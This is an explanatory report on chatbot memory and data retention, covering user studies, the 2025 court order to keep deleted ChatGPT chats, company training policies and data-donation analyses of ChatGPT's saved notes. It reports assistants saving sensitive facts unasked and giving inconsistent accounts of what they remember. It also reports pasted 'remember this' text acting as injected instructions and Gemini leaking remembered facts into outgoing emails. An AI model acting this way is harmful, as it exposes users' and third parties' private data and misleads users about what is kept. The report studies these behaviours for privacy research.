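Two more of the paper's figures seem to count the people who didn't know that ChatGPT was writing notes or using them, but both are ambiguous. On writing, the paper reports that 30 of the 40 participants were unaware of "the notification when memory and context were added". Taken literally, this means that 30 people missed a notice, and some of them may have known about the memory in another way. But the same sentence begins "Without explicit notification", so there may have been no notice to miss. On use, the paper reports that 28 participants were totally unaware, but the next sentence refers to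 "these 28 participants who were aware". If the second version is right, only 12 were unaware.

Thirty-five participants had never opened the panel for managing saved memories. Of the five who had, three deleted everything and two kept everything. Thirty-six participants had never noticed private information in their saved memories. When asked why they might want to manage them, 35 mentioned privacy and 14 mentioned accuracy.

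It is hard to say how many of these people were mistaken about their own accounts. Zhang, Ye and colleagues counted earlier messages in the current chat as "memory", along with saved notes. The paper came out in October 2024, weeks after OpenAI had made saved memory generally available to free users. Someone who used free ChatGPT that summer and had never opened the memory panel may not have had one, in which case "it only remembers this chat" would have been correct. The study is better evidence that people had not noticed a new feature than that they held false beliefs about it.

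### An interface that shows what the notes reveal

The same team built MemoAnalyzer, a browser plug-in that shows people, while they chat, what is in memory and what could be inferred from it. Notes that can look harmless one at a time may together reveal something the user never stated. For example, remarks about long hours and questions about starting a business may suggest that someone wants to leave their job.

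After the user sends a message, the plug-in passes the current chat and all saved notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o, with instructions to infer as much sensitive personal information as possible. Each inference appears in a coloured block beside the chat. A sensitivity score from 0 to 1 sets the block's colour, which shifts proportionally from light blue (RGB 109, 172, 255) at 0 to light red (RGB 255, 117, 117) at 1. A confidence score, also from 0 to 1, sets the opacity, so doubtful inferences look faint. Clicking on a block opens the messages and notes behind the inference, with the relevant words in yellow. The user can then edit the messages, or edit or delete the notes, and the plug-in replaces the stored versions.

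Thirty-six people, again young and from a campus, tried three systems over five days. One was MemoAnalyzer, and another was the team's replica of ChatGPT's memory, with an ordinary panel for managing notes. The third had no memory, so participants copied and pasted what they needed from earlier chats. They used each system for connected tasks about work, study or daily life, and the team asked them to disguise their real details.

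At the end, the researchers used language models to infer private information from the data 25 of the participants had left. GPT-4o found 22.3% fewer items with MemoAnalyzer than with the ChatGPT replica, but only 4.6% fewer than with the system that had no memory. Tasks took similar amounts of time, averaging 460 seconds with MemoAnalyzer, 426 with the replica and 463 with copying and pasting. Twenty-nine of the 36 participants said the notifications made them more aware of privacy.

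The evidence for the reduction is weaker than the paper suggests. The team reports *p* < .01 for GPT-4o and for Qwen-72B, a Chinese model, and *p* < .05 for the smaller Qwen-7B, but the F statistics printed beside them correspond to *p*-values of about 0.02 for the first two and 0.08 for Qwen-7B. The test with GPT-4o was also partly circular, since participants had spent the week removing what GPT-4o had pointed out to them. The similar result with Qwen-72B helps to answer that objection.

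A bigger limitation is that MemoAnalyzer edited a store that the researchers controlled. They write that when users modify or delete their data, they effectively remove the risk from future training. But the company behind a commercial product may already have made other copies, which a plug-in can't reach. The researchers also measured whether people felt more aware and in control, but not whether they could correctly predict what ChatGPT would keep. The link from an inference back to the words behind it, which the ordinary list of notes did not have, is the part of the design most likely to help people predict this.

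### Four pictures of one feature

In August 2025, Zhang, Ma and colleagues published *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, based on interviews with 18 Chinese users aged 19 to 27, mostly students. RAG is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds stored text and adds it to the prompt. The team sorted participants' ideas about memory into four mental models. Whether a participant's belief was correct depended on which memory features their account had. The paper gives no date for the interviews, but the team consulted OpenAI's page about saved memory in August 2024. They write about saved notes, not ChatGPT's use of whole chat histories, which came in 2025.

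| What the person believed | ChatGPT without saved memory | ChatGPT with saved memory on, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory is a buffer that lasts for one chat | Right about replies, though OpenAI kept the transcript | Wrong about the notes, right about the rest of the old chat |
| Memory is an addition to the training data | Wrong about how replies draw on earlier messages, right that OpenAI could train on chats | Wrong about how notes reach a new chat, right that OpenAI could train on them too |
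| Memory is an active process that picks out and summarises what matters | Wrong, since no such process carried anything over to new chats | Close to how it worked |
| "I don't know how it works" | No false belief, but no help in deciding what to share | The same |

One person who held the buffer view said that memory "exists in the same dialogue, but not across dialogues". This had been true of ChatGPT for more than a year, so people had learned to open a new chat when it got stuck on a bad instruction. One participant did this when ChatGPT kept revising code to meet the first requirement they had given. Opening a new chat still worked after saved memory arrived, unless ChatGPT had saved the bad instruction in a note.

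People who linked memory with training tended to worry more. One person imagined the company "taking past chat data, re-labeling it" and training the model on it, and feared that this had been happening from the beginning. Zhang, Ma and colleagues rightly treat this as a misunderstanding of memory, though it was a reasonable description of what OpenAI's terms allowed.

The best account came from a software engineering student, who thought the model analysed a conversation, extracted the points it needed and put them in a separate "memory". The student also guessed that users could trigger this by telling the model to remember something. Another participant described earlier text being added before each new question, which is how the context window works within a chat. The paper puts both accounts in the active-process group, although they describe different mechanisms and only the first keeps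 information after the chat ends.

Before asking how memory worked, the interviewers explained retrieval-augmented generation and checked that participants had understood it, so some of the better descriptions may owe something to that explanation. The buffer view is more striking because people held it just after hearing that software could store text and retrieve it later. The paper doesn't report how many people held each view, and some participants appear under more than one. Counts from 18 young, well-educated people would have been weak evidence about users in general.

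Participants were also confused about the controls. One wanted a way to turn memory off for a while, like a browser's incognito window, although ChatGPT had offered temporary chats since February 2024. Another, who had switched memory on but never opened the page for managing it, complained that ChatGPT announced new memories but "won't tell you which memory was used", and wondered whether it used all of them by default. Going by the instructions Willison had printed, that guess was about right, since the notes went into every later conversation, relevant or not.

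After deleting a memory in the app, the student who had described saved memory so well said, "I remain skeptical whether it will be deleted from their database." Under the current policy in its *Data usage for consumer services FAQ*, OpenAI removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, with exceptions that include data it has already separated from the person's identity. A user could not check this from the app, where a deleted chat looks the same throughout the 30 days.

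## Whole chat histories as memory and deleted chats kept by court order, 2025

In January 2025, ChatGPT users could see what the assistant carried from one chat to the next by opening the settings and reading their list of saved memories. On 10 April, OpenAI began letting ChatGPT draw on all past conversations as well as saved memories for paying Plus and Pro subscribers. Free users got a lighter version on 3 June, which used their recent conversations. OpenAI left the feature off for people who had already opted out of memory.

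OpenAI wanted to fix the notes, which went out of date and missed whatever ChatGPT had not written down. In its 2026 account, OpenAI dates the first version of "dreaming" to this update. Dreaming is a background process that goes through a user's chat history and selects what to remember, so the user no longer has to say "remember this".

Christina Wadsworth Kaplan, who led OpenAI's work on personalisation, described the benefit in Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you*. She asked ChatGPT which vaccinations she needed for a trip. A nurse had suggested four, but ChatGPT added a fifth because of lab results she had uploaded earlier, and the nurse agreed.

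The update also made ChatGPT work more the way many people already believed it did. Willison had spent part of 2024 explaining that chatbots don't remember everything people tell them. In *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier* (2025), he conceded that his explanation was no longer true for ChatGPT's paying subscribers.

### The Half Moon Bay sign

Soon after the update, Willison gave ChatGPT a photo of his dog, Cleo, and asked it to dress her in a pelican costume. It did, but it also added a large blue sign behind her reading "Half Moon Bay", which he had not asked for. When he asked why the sign was there, ChatGPT replied that it suited the setting of the photo and that he had mentioned being in Half Moon Bay before. He told it to "ditch the sign", and it produced the picture he had wanted.

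ChatGPT's explanation is weak evidence by itself, but Willison later got ChatGPT to print the information about him in its context window, which included his home in Half Moon Bay and his fondness for pelicans. A model would be unlikely to pick his town by chance, though it might add a beach to any picture with a pelican.

The sign was easy to notice and did no harm. Willison had more trouble when he tested o3, an OpenAI model that was good at working out where photos had been taken. He gave it an ambiguous picture of his neighbourhood, then realised it could tell from his earlier chats where he lived. He had to start the experiment again because a correct guess would not have been evidence of the model's skill. Someone who didn't know about the new memory could easily have published the result.

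### A profile with no page of its own

Willison first assumed that ChatGPT searched his old chats for relevant passages. An investigation by the security researcher Johann Rehberger persuaded him that ChatGPT instead kept a detailed summary of past conversations, updated it often, and added it to the context window at the start of each new chat.

Users had no page where they could read this summary, but some found that ChatGPT would print it if they asked for the text under four particular headings. Willison's summary covered how he liked ChatGPT to respond, what he had discussed, facts about him, and data about his use of the product. It described him as someone who often cross-checks information and likes practical content "underneath the playful tone". It also contained his phone model, the age of his account and a rating of his recent messages, with 30 of the last 121 counted as "good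 interaction quality" and nine as bad.

Much of this was derived information, which hardly anyone in Murillo and colleagues' study of deletion had mentioned. For example, Willison had never told ChatGPT that a quarter of his messages were good. At least one entry was impossible, because it listed him as active on two days in a one-day period. Overall, though, he thought the summary was well judged, and he was relieved that a few silly conversations had not dominated it.

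He objected to losing control. He had been able to browse the old notes and delete any that got in the way of his work, but he could only turn the new material on or off as a whole. Samir Ahmed, also of OpenAI's personalisation team, told Axios that users could delete any memory in the settings, delete the associated chat, or tell ChatGPT what to forget. However, the settings page listed only the saved notes, and to delete the right chat, users had to guess which one had contributed to the summary. OpenAI did not add an overview page for this material until 2026.

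OpenAI also suggested asking ChatGPT what it remembered, but when Willison asked it how to opt out of the new feature, it couldn't tell him. He concluded that archiving a conversation would stop it from influencing later ones. If that was right in May 2025, it may not be now, because OpenAI currently tells people who want to remove remembered information to check archived chats as well as regular ones.

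The update also included older chats. Willison's summary drew on conversations going back to June 2024, when ChatGPT carried over only its notes. Anyone who had kept a subject in its own chat, expecting it to stay there, could now find it affecting unrelated ones. In August 2025, OpenAI restored some of this separation with project-only memory, which lets chats within a project draw on each other but not on chats outside it. Outside chats can't draw on those in the project either.

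### The order to keep deleted chats

A month after the memory update, a court changed what happened when people deleted a chat. The New York Times had sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, and the paper and other news publishers wanted ChatGPT's output logs as possible evidence. In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona T. Wang refused to make OpenAI preserve all of them, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete.

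By May, OpenAI had not said whether it would preserve deleted conversations without a court order, and the publishers had submitted figures suggesting that a significant number had been deleted. On 13 May, Wang's order in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The order applied from then on, even when a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it.

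OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider, and she refused three days later. At a hearing on 27 May, she assured the company that the order was "not forever", according to Bloomberg Tax's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025). OpenAI then took its objection to the district judge, Sidney Stein, arguing in its filing in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025) that the order disregarded the privacy decisions of hundreds of millions of users. Stein rejected the challenge on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he thought it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

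In *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands*, OpenAI's chief operating officer told users that the order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team (Lightcap, 2025). It also covered businesses that used OpenAI's models through its programming interface, unless OpenAI had agreed to store nothing. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or ChatGPT Edu, the versions for large organisations and universities. Temporary chats on the covered plans also fell within the order's wording, since OpenAI normally deletes them after 30 days.

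A deleted chat still disappeared from the user's list, but OpenAI moved the copy it would normally have erased within 30 days to a separate store. Lightcap wrote that only a small, audited legal and security team could open this store, and only to meet legal obligations. Users were therefore wrong to think their deleted chats would soon be gone, and it was also wrong to conclude that OpenAI could now train on them. Willison pointed out that OpenAI's resistance to the order went against the common belief that it trains on everything regardless of its promises. He also expected the order to drive some business customers to competitors, which gave OpenAI a commercial motive to resist.

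The duty to preserve newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025. The terms are in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), filed on 9 October:

- OpenAI went back to deleting most chats on its normal schedule.
- It had to keep what it had already set aside, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.
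- It had to go on preserving logs from accounts linked to nearly 90 listed web domains, most of them apparently news sites, wherever the users were.

In an update on 22 October, Lightcap described the remaining store as limited data from April to September 2025. It probably begins in April because a chat deleted in the second half of that month would still have been awaiting permanent deletion when Wang issued her order. If someone in Chicago deleted a chat about a medical test in July, OpenAI could still have had a copy in its legal store that December, with no date set for its removal. OpenAI no longer had to keep such a chat from someone in Paris.

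In a separate dispute, Wang dealt with the publishers' request to read 20 million anonymised chat logs that OpenAI had retained from consumer accounts. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, the company appealed, then complied after the district judge ruled. Before handing over the chats, OpenAI ran them through a process meant to remove or mask personal details, and it restricts how the publishers can copy and print them.

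### Anthropic's change and the rules at six companies

Until the autumn of 2025, Anthropic was unusual in not training on consumers' chats unless they opted in or sent the company feedback. On 28 August, its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) announced that existing users of the Free, Pro and Max plans would see a pop-up asking whether Anthropic could use their chats and coding sessions to improve its models. They had until 8 October to decide, and after that they had to choose before they could continue using Claude.

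Anthropic presented its new terms as giving users a choice. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, describes them as a move from opt-in to opt-out. Both descriptions are fair, since Anthropic did ask users, but the new terms allow training on data from anyone who doesn't disable the setting.

If a user allows training, Anthropic can keep their chats for five years instead of 30 days. The new rules applied only to new or resumed chats, so adding a message to an old conversation brought it under them.

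Under the current rules in Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the five-year copies are in a "de-identified format". When a user deletes a chat, Anthropic removes it from its storage systems within 30 days and doesn't use it for future training. If automated systems flag a chat as breaking the usage policy, Anthropic can keep the text for two years and the safety scores for seven. Users can turn training off later, but data already in a finished model or a current training run stays there.

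By then, the other large American developers were already training on chats by default. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) analysed 28 documents from six companies as they stood in May 2025. They updated their account of Anthropic before publication.

| Company and chatbot | Trains on chats by default | Way to opt out | Keeps chats indefinitely |
|---|---|---|---|
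| Amazon (Nova) | Policies don't specify; a notice in the chatbot allows it | Not specified | Yes |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Yes, after the 2025 change | Yes | No |
| Google (Gemini) | Yes | Yes | No, 18 months unless the user changes it |
| Meta (Meta AI) | Yes | Not specified | Yes |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last column describes ordinary chats. King and colleagues also write that all six companies appeared to keep some chat data indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations and quality checks. They are less positive about Google in their text than in their table, writing that it did not offer a clear way to opt out. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, describe the opt-out as a Gemini setting within Google's My Activity pages. Google kept human-reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deleted their activity.

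The main points of the entries for OpenAI and Anthropic are still accurate. OpenAI may train on chats from personal accounts, and on what ChatGPT remembers about the user, while the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on. The "indefinitely" in OpenAI's entry means that it keeps a chat until the user deletes it. The other four companies may have changed their rules since May 2025.

Even a careful reader would have had trouble learning all this. King and colleagues had to consult at least six OpenAI documents, and for nearly every company they found practices described on secondary pages but missing from the main privacy policy. Users could also agree to training without realising it. According to Mireshghallah and Li, rating a ChatGPT reply with a thumbs up or down allowed OpenAI to train on the whole conversation, even if the user had opted out.

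### How many people knew about training

In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025), more than half of regular chatbot users did not know whether companies trained on their chats. The researchers ran the survey in June and July 2024, before any of the changes described here. They screened 3,270 adults in the United Kingdom, chosen to represent the population by age, gender and ethnicity, and invited those who used a chatbot at least once a week to the full survey. After quality checks, 906 responses remained, almost 93% of them from people who used ChatGPT.

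One question was whether the chatbot's parent company used people's inputs "to build a new version" that would give better responses. Another was whether people could opt out of this.

| Answer | Does the company use your inputs this way? | Can you opt out? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 35.8% | 14.1% |
| No | 10.5% | 9.4% |
| I don't know | 53.8% | 76.5% |

Grosse and Ebert describe the 53.8% as people who "did not know their data could be used to improve a model". These people chose the answer "I don't know", so they were unsure and may not have held a false belief. Only about one in ten said the company did not use their inputs.

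Some of that tenth may have been right, because the question was about what the company did with "your" inputs. A ChatGPT user who had opted out of training could correctly answer no, as could someone thinking of Claude, since Anthropic did not then train on chats by default. The question also did not cover memory, so a person who answered yes might still have thought that training was how ChatGPT remembered their name.

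The answers about opting out are easier to interpret, because ChatGPT did have an opt-out in 2024. Only 128 of the 906 people said they could opt out. The survey can't show whether people knew more by the end of 2025, after Anthropic had used a pop-up to ask every Claude user about opting out.

### Right in January, wrong by December

The Claude user who correctly answered no in 2024 could have given the same answer in December 2025 and been wrong. Other accurate beliefs also went out of date during 2025, and the companies publicised the changes in very different ways.

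| Belief that was accurate in January 2025 | Position in December 2025 | How users could find out |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT carries over only the notes on my list | Wrong, if the chat history setting is on | A social media post, a help page and an update added to a 2024 announcement |
| OpenAI erases a chat within about 30 days of my deleting it, barring legal or security exceptions | True of most new deletions, but many chats deleted between April and September were still in the legal store | A company statement 23 days after the court order, and an update in October |
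| Anthropic trains on my chats only if I opt in or send feedback | Wrong; it depends on a setting that allows training unless the user turns it off | A pop-up that required a selection |

A ChatGPT user could have read and understood the settings in January, never opened them again, and still ended up with false beliefs about what the system kept. Claude users at least had to respond to a pop-up, though people often click through such notices to get back to what they were doing. In both cases, people could have decided what to share based on facts that later changed, which raises the question of whether they still consented.

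Following the news only partly helped people understand what ChatGPT kept. Someone who learned of the court order in June 2025 and decided that deleting conversations was pointless would have been roughly right that summer, but wrong about most chats deleted after 26 September. Specialists had the same difficulty. Mireshghallah and Li, who say they were writing in September 2025, told readers that OpenAI's consumer users could not actually delete their data, but the company's duty to preserve newly deleted chats ended that month.

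## What ChatGPT had stored about people who donated their data

OpenAI's help pages cover what ChatGPT may keep, but not what it has kept about any particular person. Outside researchers can't look inside OpenAI's systems, so some run data donation studies, in which participants download their own records and pass them to the researchers, usually for a small payment. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to a copy of the data a company holds about them, and ChatGPT also has an export feature that people outside Europe can use.

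### Finding the notes in an exported chat

*Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) draws on archives from 300 ChatGPT users in the United States and four European countries. The researchers recruited donors through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money, and paid them $5 for their conversations and a few dollars more for other files. Donors needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. The archives contained about 825,000 exchanges, going back to December 2022. Most donors probably wrote most of their chats before hearing of the study, so they had no reason to hold back because of the researchers. But the sample leaves out light users and anyone unwilling to show strangers their chats.

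These archives record saved notes because ChatGPT writes each one by sending a message to the tool named "bio". Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, searched the conversations of 80 of the donors for the tool's confirmation message, "model set context updated". Each message in the archive links to the one before it, so the team could trace each confirmation back to the text of the note and then to the user's message that had prompted it. They found 2,050 notes, belonging to 65 of the 80 people.

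Researchers can thus read each note beside the remark that led to it, which the list in ChatGPT's settings doesn't allow. But they are reading a log of what ChatGPT wrote, which may differ from the list on the day of the export. A note could still appear in the log after the user had removed it from the list. If the user had deleted the chat instead, the note would probably be missing from the log even though ChatGPT could still use it. ChatGPT uses the same tool to write, revise and remove notes, so some of the 2,050 notes may be corrections to others. After April 2025, ChatGPT could also draw on past chats without writing a note.

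### How many notes people had asked for

Dash and colleagues found that only 84 of the 2,050 notes, or about 4%, followed a user's request to remember something. They describe ChatGPT as having created the other 96% "unilaterally". To find requests, they searched the user's message before each note for terms such as "remember", "note that", "save" and "forget".

All the listed search terms are English, but 30 of the 65 people mainly used other languages. The search would have missed a request such as the Italian "ricordati che sono vegetariano" ("remember that I'm vegetarian"). If it missed every request from these 30 people, and they accounted for half the notes and asked as often as the English speakers, the true share of requested notes would be about 8%. Keyword matching can also overcount requests, since a message containing "remember" may not be a request to save anything.

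A larger analysis with a better search got almost the same result. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) counted 7,051 memory entries from 766 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and detected no request to remember something behind 95.36% of them. The search covered requests in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, and allowed for misspellings by accepting phrases at least 80% similar to those on a list. Zaman and Hoque chose that threshold after reading 200 messages, because a looser one flagged questions such as "do you remember the news?"

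Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* gives a third count, 12,112 notes, also from 766 people. It comes from the same donations, so it isn't independent confirmation. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's *How People Use ChatGPT* describes the collection as 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people, recruited through Clickworker, a paid-task website. Zaman and Hoque give the same totals for their raw data and cite that paper as the source. Garimella also cites it.

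| Analysis | People with notes | Entries counted | No request detected | How the researchers looked for requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dash and colleagues | 65 | 2,050 | 96% | English keywords |
| Zaman and Hoque | 766 | 7,051 | 95.36% | Keywords and near matches in four languages |
| Garimella | The same 766 | 12,112 | 99.4% | Not explained |

The two totals for the same 766 people probably differ because of how the researchers counted. Zaman and Hoque combined the notes from each conversation into one entry, while Garimella seems to have counted every note separately. The share of notes that users requested also differs, at 4.64% and 0.6%, so the exact percentage depends heavily on the method. In all three analyses, though, ChatGPT wrote the great majority of its notes without being told to.

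Saving details without being asked did not break OpenAI's rules. The company's help page defined saved memories as details the user had asked ChatGPT to save, but when Dash and colleagues checked the page in January 2026, it also said that ChatGPT might save useful details unprompted.

The donations also can't show that the notes surprised anyone. Karnam and colleagues asked donors how often they used chatbots, what for, and whether they preferred AI or a search engine for finding information. The survey behind the larger dataset recorded age, gender and country. Neither asked what people thought ChatGPT remembered, so the data can't distinguish donors who knew that ChatGPT took notes and were glad of it from donors who had no idea. Zaman and Hoque write that users expect health details to stay within one chat, but they take this from earlier research and did not ask their own donors.

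The archives also don't record who saw ChatGPT's notice of a new memory, which didn't always appear when Zaman and Hoque tried the feature themselves. To find out whether users were surprised, researchers have to ask them directly, as several teams did in 2026.

### What the notes contained

Garimella estimates that about 65% of the notes recorded nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a way of working, such as a wish for concise replies. Names appeared in 14.6% of notes and locations in 4.2%.

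Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o label each note using definitions from the GDPR. They found personal data in 28% of notes and "special category" data, such as health, religion or sexual orientation, in 7%. Among the people with notes, 91% had at least one containing personal data and 35% had at least one about their health.

These labels are rough. Two of the researchers labelled 100 of the English notes by hand and agreed with each other 88% of the time, but with GPT-4o only 74% of the time on average. The 28% also rests on a narrower definition of personal data than the GDPR's. The labels mainly covered names, contact details and facts about someone's identity or circumstances, while the GDPR covers any information about an identifiable person, which would include almost any note about the user of a named account.

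The 7% matters more, because OpenAI had said ChatGPT should not save these kinds of details unasked. Seven per cent of 2,050 notes is about 140, so even if all 84 detected requests had been for sensitive notes, ChatGPT would have written around 60 others unasked. This assumes that the labels and the search for requests were roughly right, but both would have to be badly wrong to bring the number near zero.

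Among the other donors' notes, Garimella found two that contained working credentials, one of them a student's username and password for a database. Another note listed six psychiatric drugs, most with their doses. Such notes were rare, with only 84 of the 12,112, from 46 people, falling into a group that included passwords, medical records and mental health crises. GPT-5 labeled the notes, and Garimella calls the work a first pass that took a few hours and may contain errors.

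Notes about other people were more common. Garimella counted 703 notes with identifying details about someone other than the user, such as a child's name and age or a spouse's employer. More than a quarter of the 766 people had at least one such note. A colleague or former partner described in a note can't open the user's settings to find it, and most will never know it exists.

Dash and colleagues also report "psychological" content, such as fears, beliefs and intentions, in 52% of notes. One note recorded that a user "has been feeling lonely at times", despite having friends and family. But the definition was broad. GPT-4o found a desire in 73% of these notes, and a desire could be an ordinary preference, such as a taste in music. It found an emotion in 14% of them, or about 7% of all notes. The researchers agreed closely with GPT-4o on these labels, but readers may take "psychological"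 to mean something narrower.

### The 41% figure for health

Zaman and Hoque report health disclosures in 2,899 of their 7,051 entries (41.11%), but their own table gives good reason to doubt this figure. They had Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, give each entry a health category and a privacy risk score from 1 to 5, where 1 meant the entry contained no personal health data. The model gave 5,760 entries a score of 1, which leaves only 1,291 that could contain any. At least 1,608 of the 2,899 entries counted as health disclosures must therefore have received a score of 1.

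The most common category, with 1,805 entries, probably explains much of the conflict. It covered age, gender and occupation given as background to a medical question, but the model seems to have applied it to notes that merely recorded someone's age or job. By the risk scores, about 18% of entries contained some health-related information, including diet and exercise, and 5.4% scored 3 or higher, the levels for symptoms, named clinics and stigmatised conditions. Dash and colleagues used a different definition and found health data in about 4% of notes, which is much closer to 5.4% than to 41%.

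The same conflict explains a smaller discrepancy in the figures for whole chats. Zaman and Hoque analysed 179,057 chats and report 38,165 with health information and 141,229 without, which adds up to 337 too many. That many chats had a health category but scored "no risk", so they were apparently counted twice. Going by the risk scores, 37,828 chats contained health information, which makes the total correct. Using the risk scores hardly changes the result for chats, about 21% of which contained health information either way, but it cuts the result for notes by more than half.

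About 3.6% of both chats and memory entries had one of the two highest risk scores. Symptoms made up 16% of the health disclosures in chats but only 4.3% of those in memory. These figures don't support Zaman and Hoque's further argument that ChatGPT's memory disproportionately keeps high-risk diagnostic details.

Zaman and Hoque are more convincing when they argue that stored notes can go out of date. In one of their examples, with details altered to protect the donor, a note reads "User experiences a persistent dry cough" and also mentions a low evening fever. The person had asked about a passing illness, but the note is undated and in the present tense, so months later ChatGPT could treat it as a fact about the person's current health. Zaman and Hoque don't count how often this happened.

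### Whether the notes were accurate

Dash and colleagues conclude that 84% of notes were "directly grounded" in what people had written, but this figure measures shared words, not accuracy. For each note, the team calculated the share of its words that appeared anywhere in the person's earlier messages and notes, then averaged the results. Common words such as "is" and "the" appear in almost any long history, so they would usually count as matches even if the note were wrong. When the team compared each note only with the message that had prompted it, the average fell to 47%.

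In a second, more informative test, the researchers gave GPT-4o each note with the person's history and asked whether the note followed from the history. GPT-4o judged that the person had said what was in 77% of the notes, in the same or similar words. It rated another 14% as reasonable inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Two of the researchers checked 50 notes and mostly agreed with GPT-4o.

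Some of the apparently unsupported notes were probably correct. One person uploaded a file and asked for a cover letter, and ChatGPT noted the person's name. GPT-4o didn't have access to the file, so it found no support for the name. Other notes went slightly beyond what the person had said. Someone asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT wrote, "User likes Nirvana." That is a sensible guess, but the person might have been choosing music for a friend.

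The history that GPT-4o consulted also included earlier notes. If ChatGPT misunderstood someone in March and repeated the mistake in a new note in May, the March note could count as support for the May one. The 77% therefore shows that the history usually supported ChatGPT's notes, but not that the notes were all true.

### Rewriting the question before ChatGPT sees it

Dash and colleagues also built a tool, Attribution Shield, to stop sensitive details from reaching the notes. It works on a message before the user sends it:

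1. A separate language model, running outside ChatGPT, reads the message and the few before it.
2. It predicts the note that ChatGPT might write, and picks out any personal data in the message.
3. It suggests a more general wording. For "I really need to quit smoking cannabis", the researchers give "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?"

They made one version of the tool by training the model further on about 87 examples from five donors, and another by putting ten examples in the prompt. Both predicted ChatGPT's notes fairly well. Two of the researchers compared the predictions with the real notes and rated 78% from the first version and 84% from the second as very similar.

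The researchers tested the rewriting on about 36 messages that had each led to a note without any earlier conversation. GPT-4o judged whether the original or the rewritten message revealed less about the user. It picked the rewritten message 94.4% of the time for the trained version of the rewriter and every time for the other version. Two of the researchers thought the rewritten messages still led to useful answers in 87% and 91% of cases.

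The test was small and its goal fairly easy, since removing "I" from a sentence nearly always makes it less personal. The team did not report sending the rewritten messages to ChatGPT with memory switched on, so it is unknown how many notes the tool would have prevented. ChatGPT might still record an interest in quitting cannabis from a rewritten message. In one of the researchers' examples, a woman gives her age, weight, symptoms and blood sugar result and asks about diabetes. A general question would protect her privacy but might get her a worse answer.

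The prediction in the second step may be more useful than the rewriting. Someone who saw the predicted note before sending a message could learn what ChatGPT tends to save. Dash and colleagues did not test the tool with users, so nobody yet knows whether they would learn this.

### Telling an assistant invented facts and asking for them back

Data donation depends on what the company includes in the export. Zaman and Hoque write that, to the best of their knowledge, ChatGPT's current export no longer includes memory entries. Both sets of donations cover the older saved notes, and the same method may not work for ChatGPT's newer memory. Zaman and Hoque also found no comparable record when they exported their own data from Claude and Gemini.

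*FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) used two invented people, each with 83 personal facts, instead of exported data. In June and July 2026, the researchers had software tell these facts to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Microsoft's Copilot and the companion chatbot Replika, all on free accounts, during ordinary tasks such as writing emails. They chose unusual facts that an assistant would be unlikely to guess. Because they knew exactly what they had disclosed, they could check each assistant's memory against it.

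In one part of the study, the researchers deleted the chats but left the assistant's memory in place. They then looked for the facts on the assistant's memory page, asked "What do you remember about me?", and asked about each fact separately. These results are for invented people who had never used words such as "remember". The last column is the memory page figure plus the gap that the researchers report.

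| Assistant | Facts on the memory page | Facts in reply to the general question | Facts in reply to specific questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 39.8% | 31.3% | 71.1% |
| Gemini | None | 16.9% | 30.1% |
| Copilot | None | 18.1% | 34.9% |
| Claude | 25.3% | 6.0% | 25.3% |
| Replika | 38.6% | 42.2% | 48.2% |

Jarin and colleagues report that visible memory reveals around 20% less than the assistants store, measured in percentage points. On average, the memory pages showed 21% of the facts and specific questions recovered 42%, so a user who read the whole page would have found only about half of what the assistant could recall. Claude was the exception, with no gap.

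Asking the assistant was not a reliable substitute for checking the page. ChatGPT and Claude gave fewer facts in answer to the general question than the page did. In one exchange, Copilot said it did not have the user's date of birth when asked for it directly, then gave it in reply to a differently worded prompt.

Pasted text could also add to memory. In a second version of the experiment, the invented people pasted in emails and documents that contained phrases such as "remember this", then asked for help with the text. The share of facts stored, counting all three ways of looking, rose from 39.8% to 65.1% for Copilot and from 31.3% to 47.0% for Claude. ChatGPT already stored most of the facts, and its share rose by only 3.6 points. An assistant can treat the contents of a colleague's email as instructions, even if the person who pasted it in only wanted a summary. A keyword search of donated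 chats would also wrongly count the pasted phrases as the user's own requests.

The researchers also showed that remembered facts could leak out of the account. They gave Gemini access to email and used prompts designed to draw the facts out. Of the 83 facts, 59 appeared at least once in an email to an outside recipient, although nobody had mentioned them in that conversation. The test did not measure how often such leaks would happen in normal use.

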